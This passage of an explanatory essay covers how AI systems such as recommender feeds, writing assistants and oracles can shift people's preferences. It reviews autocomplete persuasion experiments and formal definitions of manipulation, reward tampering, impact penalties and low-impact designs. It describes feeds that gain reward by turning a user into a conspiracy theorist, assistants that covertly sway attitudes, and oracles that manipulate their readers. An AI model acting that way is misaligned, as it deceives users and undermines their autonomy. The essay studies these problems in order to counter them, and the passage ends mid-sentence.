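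Sterling Williams-Ceci, Maurice Jakesch and others followed this up with two experiments, published in *Science Advances* as *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*. Dolan (2026) describes their design and results in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized tests in education. One group wrote without help. A second group saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favour the tests, and could accept them by pressing tab. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments, then wrote without suggestions.

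Afterwards, people who had seen the suggestions were nearly half a point more favourable to the tests, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote without help. The suggestions also had a stronger effect than the list. About 30% of those who saw suggestions accepted none of them, and Dolan reports that their views shifted too. That finding is less secure, because this group was not randomly assigned and may have differed from the others beforehand.

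The second experiment had 1,097 participants and four topics: the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms and fracking. This time the researchers asked participants for their opinions weeks before the writing task. The opinions of those who then wrote with biased suggestions from GPT-4 shifted towards the AI's side, while the control group's did not change. Most participants who saw biased suggestions considered the AI reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced them. The researchers warned some people about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards, but neither reduced the shift.

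"Without AI" here means precisely writing the same essay in the same program on the same day, with no suggestions on the screen. As with VanderWeele's pill, only the random assignment has to come out differently, and the rest of the world can stay as it was. Unspecified details, such as the minute someone starts typing, are unlikely to matter much. The list of arguments provides a second comparison, for measuring what the suggestions add beyond the arguments they contain.

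As in any experiment, we still don't know what a single participant would have thought without the suggestions. The woman's support in a world that never had AI is also unknown, and it may be undefined.

These results also hold only for a society that already has AI, and adding them up does not give AI's total effect. The experiments measured attitudes soon after a single essay, and it is unclear whether the shift lasts or grows with repetition. The shift cannot keep growing by the same amount with each essay, because ten shifts of nearly half a point would exceed the scale's four-point range.

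## Definitions of manipulation that compare with inaction

Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people want, have based formal definitions of manipulation on a comparison similar to the one in the autocomplete experiments. They compare how a person's preferences change with how those preferences would have changed if the system had done nothing, and count any difference as the system's influence.

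The main concern behind these definitions is a system that changes people to do better at its own task. A recommendation feed that maximizes clicks over several months can learn what a user likes, but it can also make her easier to please or predict. The number of clicks doesn't show which of the two happened.

### A feed of random items

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, looked for a way to detect the preference changes a new feed would cause, before a company releases it. They picked a few kinds of change that they considered fairly safe and flagged large departures from those for further investigation, without trying to define bad changes.

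Ideally, they would compare a user with an "omniscient" version of herself, who has direct access to all content and can take it all in. No such person exists, so they instead use a feed that shows items at random. They call the resulting changes "natural preference shifts" and describe the random feed as an approximation to having no recommender at all.

An all-knowing user, a user of a random feed and a person with no feed could end up with quite different preferences. The all-knowing user would find the few videos she cares about, which a random feed might never show her. The person with no feed might spend the evening with friends. A random feed also depends on what the platform holds. If AI systems wrote 60% of the posts, about 60% of what a random feed shows would be written by AI. A random feed removes one algorithm's choices but is not an AI-free baseline.

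Carroll and colleagues measure the distance from a safe change through the items a user chooses:

D = sum over chosen items of (her liking for the item − the liking she would have had after the safe change)

Suppose a woman likes politics videos at 0.9 and cooking videos at 0.3 with the company's feed, but would like them at 0.2 and 0.8 with a random feed. Each politics video she picks adds 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 to D, and each cooking video adds 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5. If she picks five politics videos and seven cooking videos, D is zero, although her tastes have changed a great deal. D measures how much better the videos she picks suit her actual preferences than the preferences she would have had with the random feed, so it isn't a distance in the ordinary sense.

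To discourage large shifts, the researchers changed the feed's objective to a penalized one that adds up how much users like the chosen items under their preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and their natural preferences. They tested it on simulated users whose choices became more predictable when their preferences moved to certain places, so a feed could gain by moving them there. The table compares two feeds trained for long-term results with reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method.

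| Users' liking for the items they chose, judged by | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Their preferences at the time (engagement) | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Their initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Their natural preferences | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum, before rounding | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The penalty reduced engagement by about 30%, but it also cut the distance from natural preferences from 8.58 (7.49 + 1.09) to 0.71 (5.28 − 4.57). The rise in the summed score shows that the training worked, because the penalized feed was trained to increase that sum, so it isn't evidence that users were better off.

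In the simulation, the researchers knew how users would respond to a random feed because they had written the rules. A company would have to estimate this from records of what real users chose on earlier feeds. The team also tested this approach, using a model that learned from simulated records. The penalized feed trained on this model still scored 15.52, against 3.36 for an unpenalized one. But real records come from people who also use assistants, search engines and other feeds, so the estimate would describe a random feed in a world that still has all this other AI. Carroll and colleagues say they designed the simulation to make manipulation advantageous, so it doesn't show how often real feeds manipulate people.

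### Bob and the conspiracy theories

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) generalises the idea beyond feeds. Alignment researchers often describe an AI's task as a Markov decision process. At each step, the AI's action changes the state of the world, and a fixed reward function gives the AI a score. The paper lets the reward function change too. The function represents how a person would rate the AI's actions, and it depends on her "cognitive state", written θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs and mood and can be changed by the AI's actions.

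Their definition of influence needs an inaction policy, the rule under which the AI always takes the action that stands for doing nothing. Natural preference evolution is the way a person's preferences would change under that policy. Formally, it is the probability of each possible sequence of states θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on. (Carroll and colleagues call it "natural reward evolution".) A policy influences the person if

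P(θ₀, θ₁, … | policy) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, … | inaction policy)

An objective creates an incentive to influence if every policy that is best by that objective influences the person. This definition deliberately includes side effects. For example, rewarding an AI only for acting at random would create an incentive to influence if random actions happened to change people.

Their main example is a man called Bob, whose AI can either do nothing or show him conspiracy theories. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one. If the AI does nothing, he returns to his original state or stays there. His ratings of the AI's actions are as follows:

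| Bob's state | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose Bob starts in his original state and the AI maximises the sum of his ratings, each given in his state at the time. Over three steps, doing nothing totals 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 and showing conspiracy theories totals −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. The AI therefore turns him into a conspiracy theorist, although he strongly objects beforehand. Over two steps, it would leave him alone, because doing nothing would total 20 and showing conspiracy theories would total 0.

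Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. Three of them prevent this outcome by using inaction as a baseline, and under all three the AI's best choice is to do nothing. The first scores each action by the preferences Bob would have had at that moment under inaction, so showing him conspiracy theories scores −300 and doing nothing scores 30. The second maximises Bob's ratings at the time, but only allows policies under which his preferences change as they would under inaction. The third, called ParetoUD, only allows policies that every possible version of Bob rates at least as highly as inaction.

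The three objectives do less well in other cases. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would be unhappy as one. Under the inaction policy he would keep longing, so an AI following the first objective encourages him, and he ends up unhappy. Under the other two objectives the AI leaves him alone, but in many cases they allow only inaction. That is a serious limitation for a tutor or a therapy chatbot, which people use because they want to change.

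Carroll and colleagues also describe Diana, who is tired and "doomscrolling" on her couch while an AI trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. She dislikes being nudged when she is tired but is glad of it once she has exercised. Her ratings and the effects of the AI's actions are numerically identical to those in Bob's example, yet many people would approve of the nudge and disapprove of the conspiracy theories, so the mathematics alone cannot show which influence is acceptable. Doomscrolling also usually means scrolling through a recommendation feed, so Diana's "natural" state may already be partly the result of an AI system's influence.

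### When another AI keeps Bob influenced

Carroll and colleagues consider only one AI, but we can add a second in a variation that is not in their paper. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist, and another company's AI feed shows him conspiracy theories whenever the first AI does nothing. Suppose also that the first AI has a third option, showing him reliable sources, which returns him to his original state in one step despite the other feed.

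| What this AI does | Carroll and colleagues' model | With the second feed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Bob recovers (baseline) | Bob stays influenced (baseline) |
| Shows conspiracy theories | Bob stays influenced: influence | Bob stays influenced: no influence |
| Helps him return | Bob recovers: no influence | Bob recovers: influence |

The definition no longer counts maintaining Bob's state as influence, because he would have stayed in it anyway, but it now counts helping him, because that changes what would have happened.

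The first objective rates every action by the preferences Bob would have had under inaction, which in this case are those of a conspiracy theorist. Over three steps, showing him conspiracy theories scores 300 and doing nothing scores −300, so the objective favors showing him conspiracy theories even though it was designed to prevent manipulation. The second objective forbids helping him but allows showing him conspiracy theories, and ranks that above doing nothing.

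ParetoUD does better if Bob in his original state would object to what this AI does. He rates showing conspiracy theories at −100 and silence at 10, so the objective still rules out showing them. But he may care only about what he sees, not which company shows it to him. Silence is then just as bad from his point of view, because the other feed shows him conspiracy theories anyway, so ParetoUD allows this AI to show them.

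If the other company uses the same definition, it can reach the same conclusion about its own feed. As with the three interchangeable assistants, neither system has any influence by itself, yet Bob would recover if both stopped. The designers could restore the original answers by defining inaction as the silence of both systems. But each designer would then have to know what the other system does and predict how Bob would behave without either. Bob and his friends probably each use more than two AI systems. As the designers include more of these systems in the definition, they approach a comparison with a world without AI, where Bob's preferences may have no definite value.

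Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to say what an inaction policy would be in practice. In their clickbait example, for instance, "inaction" means showing the news that a feed ranked by users' votes would show, a choice they call "somewhat arbitrary". They also note that social media researchers have compared feeds with chronological feeds, random feeds, other recommenders and no platform. They think assuming an inaction policy is still useful for theory, and that designers should be especially careful about influence where inaction is hard to define.

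For an assistant the choice is no easier, since many users would respond to its silence by asking a rival's.

### What the original user would click

Other researchers start from what a system could gain by changing people. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) draw a task as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. For a feed, one arrow runs from the posts it shows to the user's opinions, and another from those opinions to the user's clicks. Because the feed is rewarded for clicks, this path gives it a possible reason to change the user's opinions, which they call an instrumental control incentive. This is narrower than Carroll and colleagues' notion of an incentive because it leaves out side effects.

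To remove the incentive, Everitt and colleagues propose a different reward. A separate model learns the user's preferences and predicts her clicks, and the feed is rewarded for the predicted clicks instead of the real ones, so changing her opinions doesn't increase its reward. The model must predict what the "original user" would click, without including the effect of posts she has already read. They suggest training it to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it individually.

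This method needs data on what the original user was like before any AI influenced them. A company could look at what people click on when they first join its feed, which would show what they liked before this feed changed them. But a woman who joins today may have spent ten years on other feeds and two years with an AI assistant, and showing her posts one at a time does not undo that influence.

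An earlier paper that Everitt co-wrote, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), applies a similar idea to AI systems that take instructions. A system rewarded for following a user's instructions could gain by steering her towards easy ones. The paper proposes that the system instead follow the instructions she would have given if it had followed a fixed "safe" policy, which designers choose to minimise its influence on her. The paper suggests that these instructions may be a good indication of "what a non-manipulated user wants". That would be true only if no other person or AI system had manipulated her.

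Even when no other AI is involved, the method may lead the system to ignore a real instruction because the user would not have given it under the safe policy. Suppose a woman asks an assistant to help her campaign against rent control, and its accurate figures then persuade her to campaign for it. Under the safe policy she would never have seen the figures, so the assistant might keep working against rent control even though she now supports it.

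*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) gives a simpler example of a goal that an AI cannot influence. Someone tells a new AI to pursue whatever goal was written on a note in an envelope an hour ago. If the AI obeys properly, it cannot gain by changing the goal. But the person who wrote the note may have asked another AI assistant what to write.

### Rewards that ignore changed preferences

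Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, combine several of these proposals. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what it should be like and easy for a system with an incentive to damage it to do so. Political beliefs are an example. A path-specific objective rewards a system for the effects of its actions, except those that pass through the delicate part. To calculate it when the delicate part is a person's preferences, a designer chooses a default course of action, predicts how the preferences would develop under it, and scores each possible action as if the person had the predicted preferences.

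Suppose a feed shows a woman one post today and one tomorrow. She clicks on cooking posts with probability 0.5 and on political posts with probability 0.4, but if she sees a political post today, her interest grows and tomorrow's probability for politics is 0.8. An ordinary feed compares the expected numbers of clicks:

| Today, tomorrow | Ordinary objective | Path-specific objective |
|---|---|---|
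| Cooking, cooking | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |
| Cooking, politics | 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 | 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 |
| Politics, cooking | 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 | 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 |
| Politics, politics | 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 | 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 |

The ordinary feed shows politics on both days because the first post makes the second more attractive. The path-specific objective leaves out that gain because it uses her interest under the default, 0.4, so cooking scores higher.

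Now suppose a rival's feed would raise her interest in politics to 0.8 by tomorrow whatever this feed does. If the default is that this feed does nothing, the designer must use 0.8. The best plan is then cooking today and politics tomorrow, for 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 clicks. This feed still has no reason to raise her interest, but it takes advantage of what the rival has done. Farquhar and colleagues describe similar behaviour in an example where a robot is hurrying to reach an ice cream before it melts and a person is blocking the shorter path. The robot won't push the person into the river, but it takes the shorter path if the person has fallen in for some other reason. They think designers often want this behaviour. It is less clear that designers should want it when the rival has manipulated the woman.

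The designer can obtain the default preferences by simulating a trusted policy, by assuming a rule for how preferences usually develop, or by using the person's preferences at the start. Simulating a trusted policy is the most principled option but requires the most knowledge. The calculation requires a person's response to the posts the system chose, given the preferences she would have had if it had chosen others. Nobody is ever in both situations, so no experiment can measure this response without further assumptions, except for effects over a single step. A simulation can combine the two situations, but the result is only as good as the simulation's assumptions about how people change.

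Farquhar and colleagues tried all three ways in a simulated feed whose users became more interested in whatever they saw. Each led to less preference drift than ordinary training, with no meaningful loss of accuracy, and using a random feed as the default policy worked slightly better than the others. But even a completely random feed caused some drift, as did feeds with no incentive to change anyone. Preferences drifted faster when a feed was accurate, because accurate feeds show people the same topics more often.

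A path-specific objective is safe only if preferences are "stable", meaning that side effects on them are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically and many sources influence them in different directions. The experiment on X gives some reason to doubt this, because X's algorithm moved users' views on policy and current news, possibly without the company intending it.

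### Wanting to want something

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, raise a different objection to the proposals of Everitt, Carroll, Farquhar and their colleagues, which is that some people are glad when a feed changes what they like. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but wishes he enjoyed them, because he feels he is missing out. Suppose one feed raises his liking for mushrooms from 20 to 60 on a 100-point scale, and another does the same to his liking for gambling videos, which he would rather not enjoy. Both feeds move him 40 points from the baseline, but he wanted only the first change.

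Meta-preferences are preferences about one's own preferences. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes them from preferences about how one's preferences come about. For example, a man may want to enjoy mushrooms but object to a company giving him that taste through subliminal messages. Ashton and Franklin conclude that only meta-preferences can separate welcome preference changes from unwelcome ones, and that a recommender could ask people before showing them something likely to change their preferences.

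This is a strong objection to measuring wrongdoing by distance from a baseline. It also explains why people react differently to Bob and Diana. Diana may wish she were someone who exercises even while she refuses the nudge, whereas Bob in his original state doesn't wish to become a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues list the same gap as a limitation of their 2024 model, in which Bob can rate the AI's actions but can't directly rate the change from one state to another. They suggest that an extended model could let him do so.

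The objection also applies to the all-knowing user. Franklin and colleagues point out that many theories equate a person's real interests with what she would want if she were fully informed and had reflected calmly. But some people feel that their true preferences show in emotional moments, so choosing calm reflection as the standard already relies on a meta-preference.

Asking people what they want to want is practical because researchers can do it today, without imagining a world without the AI. If Bob says he wishes he could stop believing in conspiracies, an AI that helps him stop is doing what he wants, whatever a second feed would have done. The case is harder if Bob is happy as he is. Ashton and Franklin admit that a recommender could change people's meta-preferences first, so that they appear to approve when it later changes their ordinary preferences. They argue that meta-preferences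 are more stable, but years of daily AI use could presumably change them too. Anyone who wants to overrule Bob must then appeal to what he wanted earlier, or argue that his beliefs are false.

### Newer definitions

Some recent work allows comparisons with baselines other than inaction. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far and how fast a system may shift a person's preferences, measured against a reference policy. The appropriate reference depends on culture and on the person's stage of development, and minimal intervention is only one possibility. For example, a program that teaches mathematics could be compared with a good human teacher, which would allow it to increase its pupils' interest in the subject.

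This solves the problem of the overcautious tutor, but the result now depends on who picks the reference. A company that compared each year's feed with the previous year's could shift users by 5 points a year, or 25 points in five years, without exceeding a limit of 5 points.

A fixed reference has the opposite danger. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that if many people use assistants that aim to satisfy their current preferences, those assistants could slow changes in a society's values by tying users to old ones. This would also distort the inaction baseline. Designers would have to look at the people around a user to estimate how her preferences would develop if the assistant did nothing. If assistants are holding those people back, it will seem natural for preferences to change little.

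Other definitions don't use a baseline. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from her. For *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), the wrong is putting the aims of a system or its designer ahead of the user's "reflective interests". The indifference view in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) judges an influence by whether it has the function of revealing reasons to the user. All three are closer to a process test, which judges how an influence works. Researchers may still need a comparison to measure how much effect the manipulation had. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, for instance, measures shifts in belief.

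### When the baseline is only this system's silence

A designer who cannot estimate what the world would be like without AI may still be able to estimate what would happen if one system did nothing. Of the approaches that use this baseline, removing the system's incentive to change people's preferences is the least affected by the lack of an AI-free comparison. Farquhar and colleagues show that their method works even if the default preferences are inaccurate, provided those preferences do not depend on the system's own actions. For example, a designer could use a person's current preferences, even after years of exposure to other AI, and the feed would still have no incentive to change them.

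That guarantee covers the feed's incentives but not its effects on the user. If the designer fixes Bob's preferences at those of a conspiracy theorist, the AI shows him conspiracy theories because he rates them at 100. This keeps him a conspiracy theorist, even though the AI does not plan for that outcome.

Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence can also still be used to test whether a single system changes Bob's preferences, given everything the other systems do. But the baseline can't be called "natural", because it may be the work of another company's feed. A finding of no influence doesn't clear the system either, since two feeds can each pass the test while jointly keeping Bob's preferences where they are.

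For the same reason, designers should not use the definition to ban influence. Such a ban would forbid an AI from helping Bob whenever another system is harming him. Carroll and colleagues' 2022 paper treats a large departure from the baseline only as a reason to investigate, which is easier to defend. A company that found its AI was changing Bob's mind about conspiracies would then check whether the AI's sources were accurate and ask Bob whether he welcomed the change.

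## Impact penalties and the choice of baseline

The definitions of manipulation above compare a person's preferences with what they would have been if one system had done nothing. Impact penalties extend this comparison to the rest of the world. Designers cannot list in advance all the damage an AI should avoid, so they lower its reward for moving the world away from a baseline. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, describe the general form, which in slightly simpler notation is

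R(s) = R_spec(s) − λ · d(s, b)

Here s is the present state of the world, b is the baseline state, and R_spec(s) is the reward the designer specified for the task. The function d(s, b) measures how far s is from b, and λ sets how much that distance matters.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a robot that could save time by walking into a vase, and another that has to break eggs to make an omelette. Suppose the shortcut is worth 1 point, the omelette is worth 50, and breaking either the vase or the eggs counts as a distance of 1. With a penalty weight of λ = 10, the first robot walks around the vase and the second still makes the omelette. If λ is 0.5, the first robot breaks the vase, and if λ is 60, the second doesn't make the omelette.

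A designer could start with a large penalty weight λ and lower it until the AI does something useful. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) warns that the useful range may be very narrow. The AI might do nothing through a million small reductions and then do something dangerous after the next one.

### The vase, the door and the car

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate a problem with this baseline using a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the world can't return to its starting state, so the agent has a reason to take the dish off the belt, a behaviour they call interference.

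Another baseline is inaction from the start, the world as it would be now if the agent had never done anything. Natural preference evolution uses the same comparison for a person's preferences. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the robot leaves it alone. But suppose the belt carries a vase that will fall off and break, and the robot is rewarded for rescuing it. In the baseline the vase is broken, so the robot is penalized for as long as the vase is intact.

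If the rescue earns 10 points and each step with an intact vase brings a penalty of 1, keeping the vase safe for five steps scores 10 − 5 = 5. Putting it back so that it breaks after one step scores 10 − 1 = 9. Undoing one's own effects in this way is called offsetting.

The third option is inaction at the last step, where the baseline is what would have happened if the agent had behaved as it did until a moment ago and then done nothing. The robot is penalized once for rescuing the vase. After that, the vase is safe whether or not the robot does anything more, so the robot has no reason to put it back.

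Offsetting can also be useful. Lindner and colleagues discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. If the baseline is inaction from the start, closing the door keeps the house closer to that baseline, so the agent closes it. If the baseline is inaction at the last step, the designer has to predict each action's delayed effects by simulating what follows if the agent then does nothing. The agent is therefore penalized for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't reduce that penalty.

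Both inaction baselines also assume that doing nothing is safe. If an AI driving a car on a highway does nothing, the car will probably crash. A penalty that uses inaction at the last step as its baseline then measures how much safe driving differs from a crash. Inaction from the start has the same problem if the AI took over from a human while the car was moving. Lindner and colleagues consider designing safe baselines for such tasks an open problem.

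Better ways of measuring distance don't remove the need to choose a baseline. Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced, measures how many states are harder or impossible for the agent to reach compared with the baseline. Attainable utility preservation measures changes in how well the agent could pursue a range of other goals. Both can distinguish breaking one vase from breaking a hundred. In Krakovna and colleagues' simulations, both avoided interference and harmful offsetting when the baseline was inaction at the last step, but simpler baselines could still cause these problems.

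Both measures also concern what the agent can do rather than what happens to the people around it. For example, if an assistant changed a woman's mind about rent control and was able to change it back, relative reachability could give it almost no penalty.

### An agent among people who already use AI

Suppose the woman installs a new assistant with an impact penalty. Her support for rent control is 70, but it would be 45 if AI had never existed. Over the next year, other AI systems would raise her support to 74 whatever this assistant does. The assistant adds another 0.25 points a month, so she ends the year at 77.

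| Baseline at the end of the year | Her support in the baseline | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 70 | 7 |
| Inaction from the start | 74 | 3 |
| Inaction at the last step (one month) | 76.75 | 0.25 |
| AI never existed | 45 | 32 |

The starting-state baseline treats 25 points of earlier AI influence as normal. It also penalizes the new assistant for the 4 points that other systems added during the year, which gives it a reason to argue against them. The baseline of inaction from the start correctly isolates the assistant's own 3 points, but it treats everything other systems did before and during the year as normal. The baseline of inaction at the last step treats even the assistant's own influence as normal after a month.

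The two inaction baselines also lead to different total penalties. Inaction at the last step penalizes each quarter of a point once, for a total of 3λ over the year. Inaction from the start penalizes the whole distance so far every month, for a total of 19.5λ. If the assistant then stops influencing her, it still incurs a penalty of 3λ every month until she returns to where she would have been.

That gives it a reason to talk her out of her new opinion, even if she based it on accurate figures. Naiff and Goel (2023) point out in *Low-impact agency* that reversing old changes can do severe harm because people may have made decisions based on them. By then, the woman may have joined a tenants' group or moved to a different flat.

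An AI can harm people by doing nothing when they depend on its help. Suppose a man used to take 85% of his medicine doses using a paper list. He threw the list away when he got an AI assistant, whose reminders raised the figure to 95%. If the reminders stopped this month, he would take only 60%.

| What the assistant does this month | Doses taken | Distance from inaction from the start (85%) | Distance from inaction this month (60%) |
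|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps reminding him | 95% | 10 | 35 |
| Stops reminding him | 60% | 25 | 0 |

If the baseline is inaction this month, the assistant incurs a penalty for sending the reminders that keep him healthy, but not for stopping them. A measure that counts only losses would remove the penalty for the reminders. It still wouldn't penalize stopping them, because the baseline has no reminders this month either.

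Inaction from the start is the better baseline here because it counts the man's dependence as one of the assistant's effects. This works only if the assistant created the dependence. If he had thrown away his list years earlier to use another company's app that has since closed, he would be at 60% under both baselines.

Even the 85% depends on what "inaction from the start" means. Armstrong and Levinstein compare the world with one in which the AI never started, whereas later designers usually imagine an agent that is present but takes no action. Lindner and colleagues note in a footnote that the two can differ, since "the mere presence of the agent can influence the environment". If the man threw away his list the day he installed the assistant, before it had sent any reminders, a silent assistant would have left him with neither a list nor reminders, and he would be at 85% only if he had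 never installed it.

### Twenty shifts of 0.1

Penalties on individual systems can also miss what those systems do together. The following example is invented and does not come from the literature. Twenty AI agents from different companies deal with the same woman, among them assistants, feeds and shopping agents. Without them, her support for a new tax would be 5 on a scale from 0 to 10. Each agent raises it by 0.1, so it is now 7. Each company tolerates a shift of up to 0.1 and penalizes only what goes beyond that:

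penalty = λ · max(0, |y − b| − 0.1)

Here y is her actual support, 7, and b is what it would be if this agent alone did nothing, 6.9. The difference is 0.1, which each company tolerates, so every agent's penalty is zero. Raising λ doesn't help, because it multiplies zero. Yet if all twenty agents did nothing, her support would be 5, so their joint shift is 2, twenty times what each company tolerates.

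The tolerance causes the problem here. Without it, each agent's penalty would be 0.1λ, and the twenty penalties would add up to 2λ, the right amount for a shift of 2. But a company that tolerates no shift penalizes its assistant for every useful answer that changes someone's mind. Squaring the distance also favours small shifts. The twenty agents' penalties would then total 20 × 0.01λ = 0.2λ, while the penalty for a single agent that caused the whole shift would be 4λ. If the agents are substitutes, like the three assistants that made the same case for rent control, each one's measured effect can be zero even without a tolerance.

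The shifts add up to 2 only because they all go in the same direction. If each agent were equally likely to push her up or down, the shifts would mostly cancel out, typically leaving her within half a point of 5. But different language models often give similar answers, so twenty agents could easily push her in the same direction.

The companies could use a shared baseline, her support if all twenty agents did nothing. They would then measure the full shift of 2. If they still tolerated a total shift of 0.1, each agent could shift her support by only 0.005. Somebody would have to know which agents she uses, estimate her views without any of them, and recalculate the limits whenever she installs another. The companies would also have to agree on how to measure distance. Any company that broke the agreement could gain influence while its rivals held back.

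*Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) describes such coordination among warehouse robots that cause no trouble individually but block a narrow corridor when several carry large shelves through it at once. Each robot first plans its own task. A central monitor then predicts the combined side effects of the plans and calculates a joint penalty. A second program divides the penalty among the robots, and each robot makes a new plan that still puts its task first.

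The program divides the penalty according to how much each robot could have reduced it by changing something under its control, such as the size of its load, while the others stayed the same. Robots that could have reduced it more get a larger share. In the example of the woman, each agent could have reduced the joint shift equally, so each would get a twentieth of the joint penalty of 1.9λ, or 0.095λ.

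The formula assigns some blame even to a robot that could not have reduced the penalty. Suppose the joint penalty is 10, the highest possible, and one of two robots could have reduced it to 4 while the other could not have reduced it at all. The first robot's share is about 6.2 and the second's is about 3.8. These shares are meant to guide new plans and, like Shapley values, don't measure what each robot caused.

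Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested the method in simulations and on real robots, and report that it reduces side effects even when only some of the robots change their plans. But their robots cooperate, and the central monitor knows every robot's plan and which side effects are bad. A warehouse owner can arrange this, but to do the same, twenty competing companies would have to share records of what their systems tell the same woman, and she might not want that any more than they would.

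### Defining "off" by a chance event

Armstrong and Levinstein propose an unusually precise definition of a world without a particular AI. The signal that starts the AI travels through a wire, part of which passes through an unstable gas with a tiny chance of blocking it. If the signal arrives, an event they call X, the AI starts. If the gas blocks it, the AI stays off. One of their penalties is

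R = max over w of |P(w | X) − P(w | not X)|

Here w is a rough description of the world, based on millions or billions of measurements such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. P(w | X) is the probability of that description if the signal arrives. If one description has a probability of 0.31 with the AI and 0.30 without it, and no other description's probability differs by more, the penalty is 0.01.

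The signal must have a real chance of failing because of how conditional probability works:

P(w | not X) = P(w and not X) / P(not X)

If the signal could never fail, this would mean dividing by zero. A one-in-a-million chance of failure is enough, so the designers can still be almost certain that their AI will start. The device also avoids having to decide where a world without AI would have departed from actual history. History is the same until the gas blocks the signal, and nobody has to explain why engineers would build an AI and then not use it.

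Comparing probabilities also avoids penalizing the AI for accidents it could not foresee. Suppose it serves an unpredictable voter apricots instead of biscuits, and partly because of this, he casts the deciding vote for one candidate in an election. With biscuits, a different candidate would have won, but nobody could have predicted that. The AI's choice hardly changed the probability of either result, so its impact counts as low.

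People's reactions are harder to deal with. If the signal fails, the engineers will probably notice and try again, so the AI may soon be running in the baseline world too. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest sealing the AI in a box so that nobody can see whether it is on. Any visible effects would then come from its decisions rather than its existence. That could work for a machine in a laboratory, but not for an assistant that people talk to every day.

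The device defines the absence of one system while all the others keep running. If the gas blocks assistant A's signal, the woman opens assistant B. Defining the absence of twenty systems in the same way requires every signal to fail. If each has its own wire and a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, the chance that all twenty fail by coincidence is 10⁻⁶⁰. Because that isn't zero, the conditional probability is still defined. But suppose there is also a one-in-a-billion chance that a solar storm destroys all twenty systems. If all we know is that every system is off, a storm is about 10⁵¹ times as likely an explanation as a coincidence. The "AI-free baseline" would then be the wrong comparison, because it would describe how people think after a solar storm.

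Designers could avoid this by connecting all twenty systems to a single start signal. One chance failure would then turn them all off, which would define their joint effect from that day on. But the companies would have to agree on the signal before launch, and it could not cover systems that have been running for years, because the woman would still begin at 70 if the signal failed today.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), on the risks of AI systems that predict what people would write or do, describes a similar difficulty. It considers asking such a system to predict a world in which other powerful AIs are unlikely, for example after a solar flare, a nuclear war or a collapse in AI investment. Users can't directly specify that no AI exists in that world, only what they would observe there, such as news reports. If the observations are improbable enough, the system may predict that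 a powerful AI faked them.

Armstrong and Levinstein recognise that several AIs with low individual impact could have a large impact together. They suggest making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist and what they produce, though they call this a patch, not a proof of safety. Indifference might stop AIs from deliberately working together, but it doesn't solve the problem of the twenty agents. An agent that ignored the other nineteen would compare 5.1 with 5 instead of 7 with 6.9, and would still find a shift of only 0.1.

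Elsewhere, Armstrong and Levinstein deliberately use indifference to produce a large joint impact. Two AIs, Alice and Bob, must aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. Alice supplies one coordinate and Bob the other, and each plans only for the case where the other is off. In that case the laser misses, so each AI counts its own impact as low. But both are on, so the laser hits the asteroid.

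### Answers that nobody reads

An AI that only answers questions, called an oracle in AI safety, can still influence the events it predicts. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) describe a way to stop an oracle from gaining by manipulating its readers. Occasionally, at random, an automatic system hides the oracle's answer from everyone, waits to see what happens, and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The rest of the time, people read the answer, but the oracle gets no reward. Its best strategy is therefore to predict what will happen if nobody reads its answer. The hidden answers are similar to a holdout group, except that the system withholds answers to some questions rather than a feature from some users.

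They tested the idea on invented companies whose profits depend partly on the oracle's forecast. If people read the forecast, the profit is

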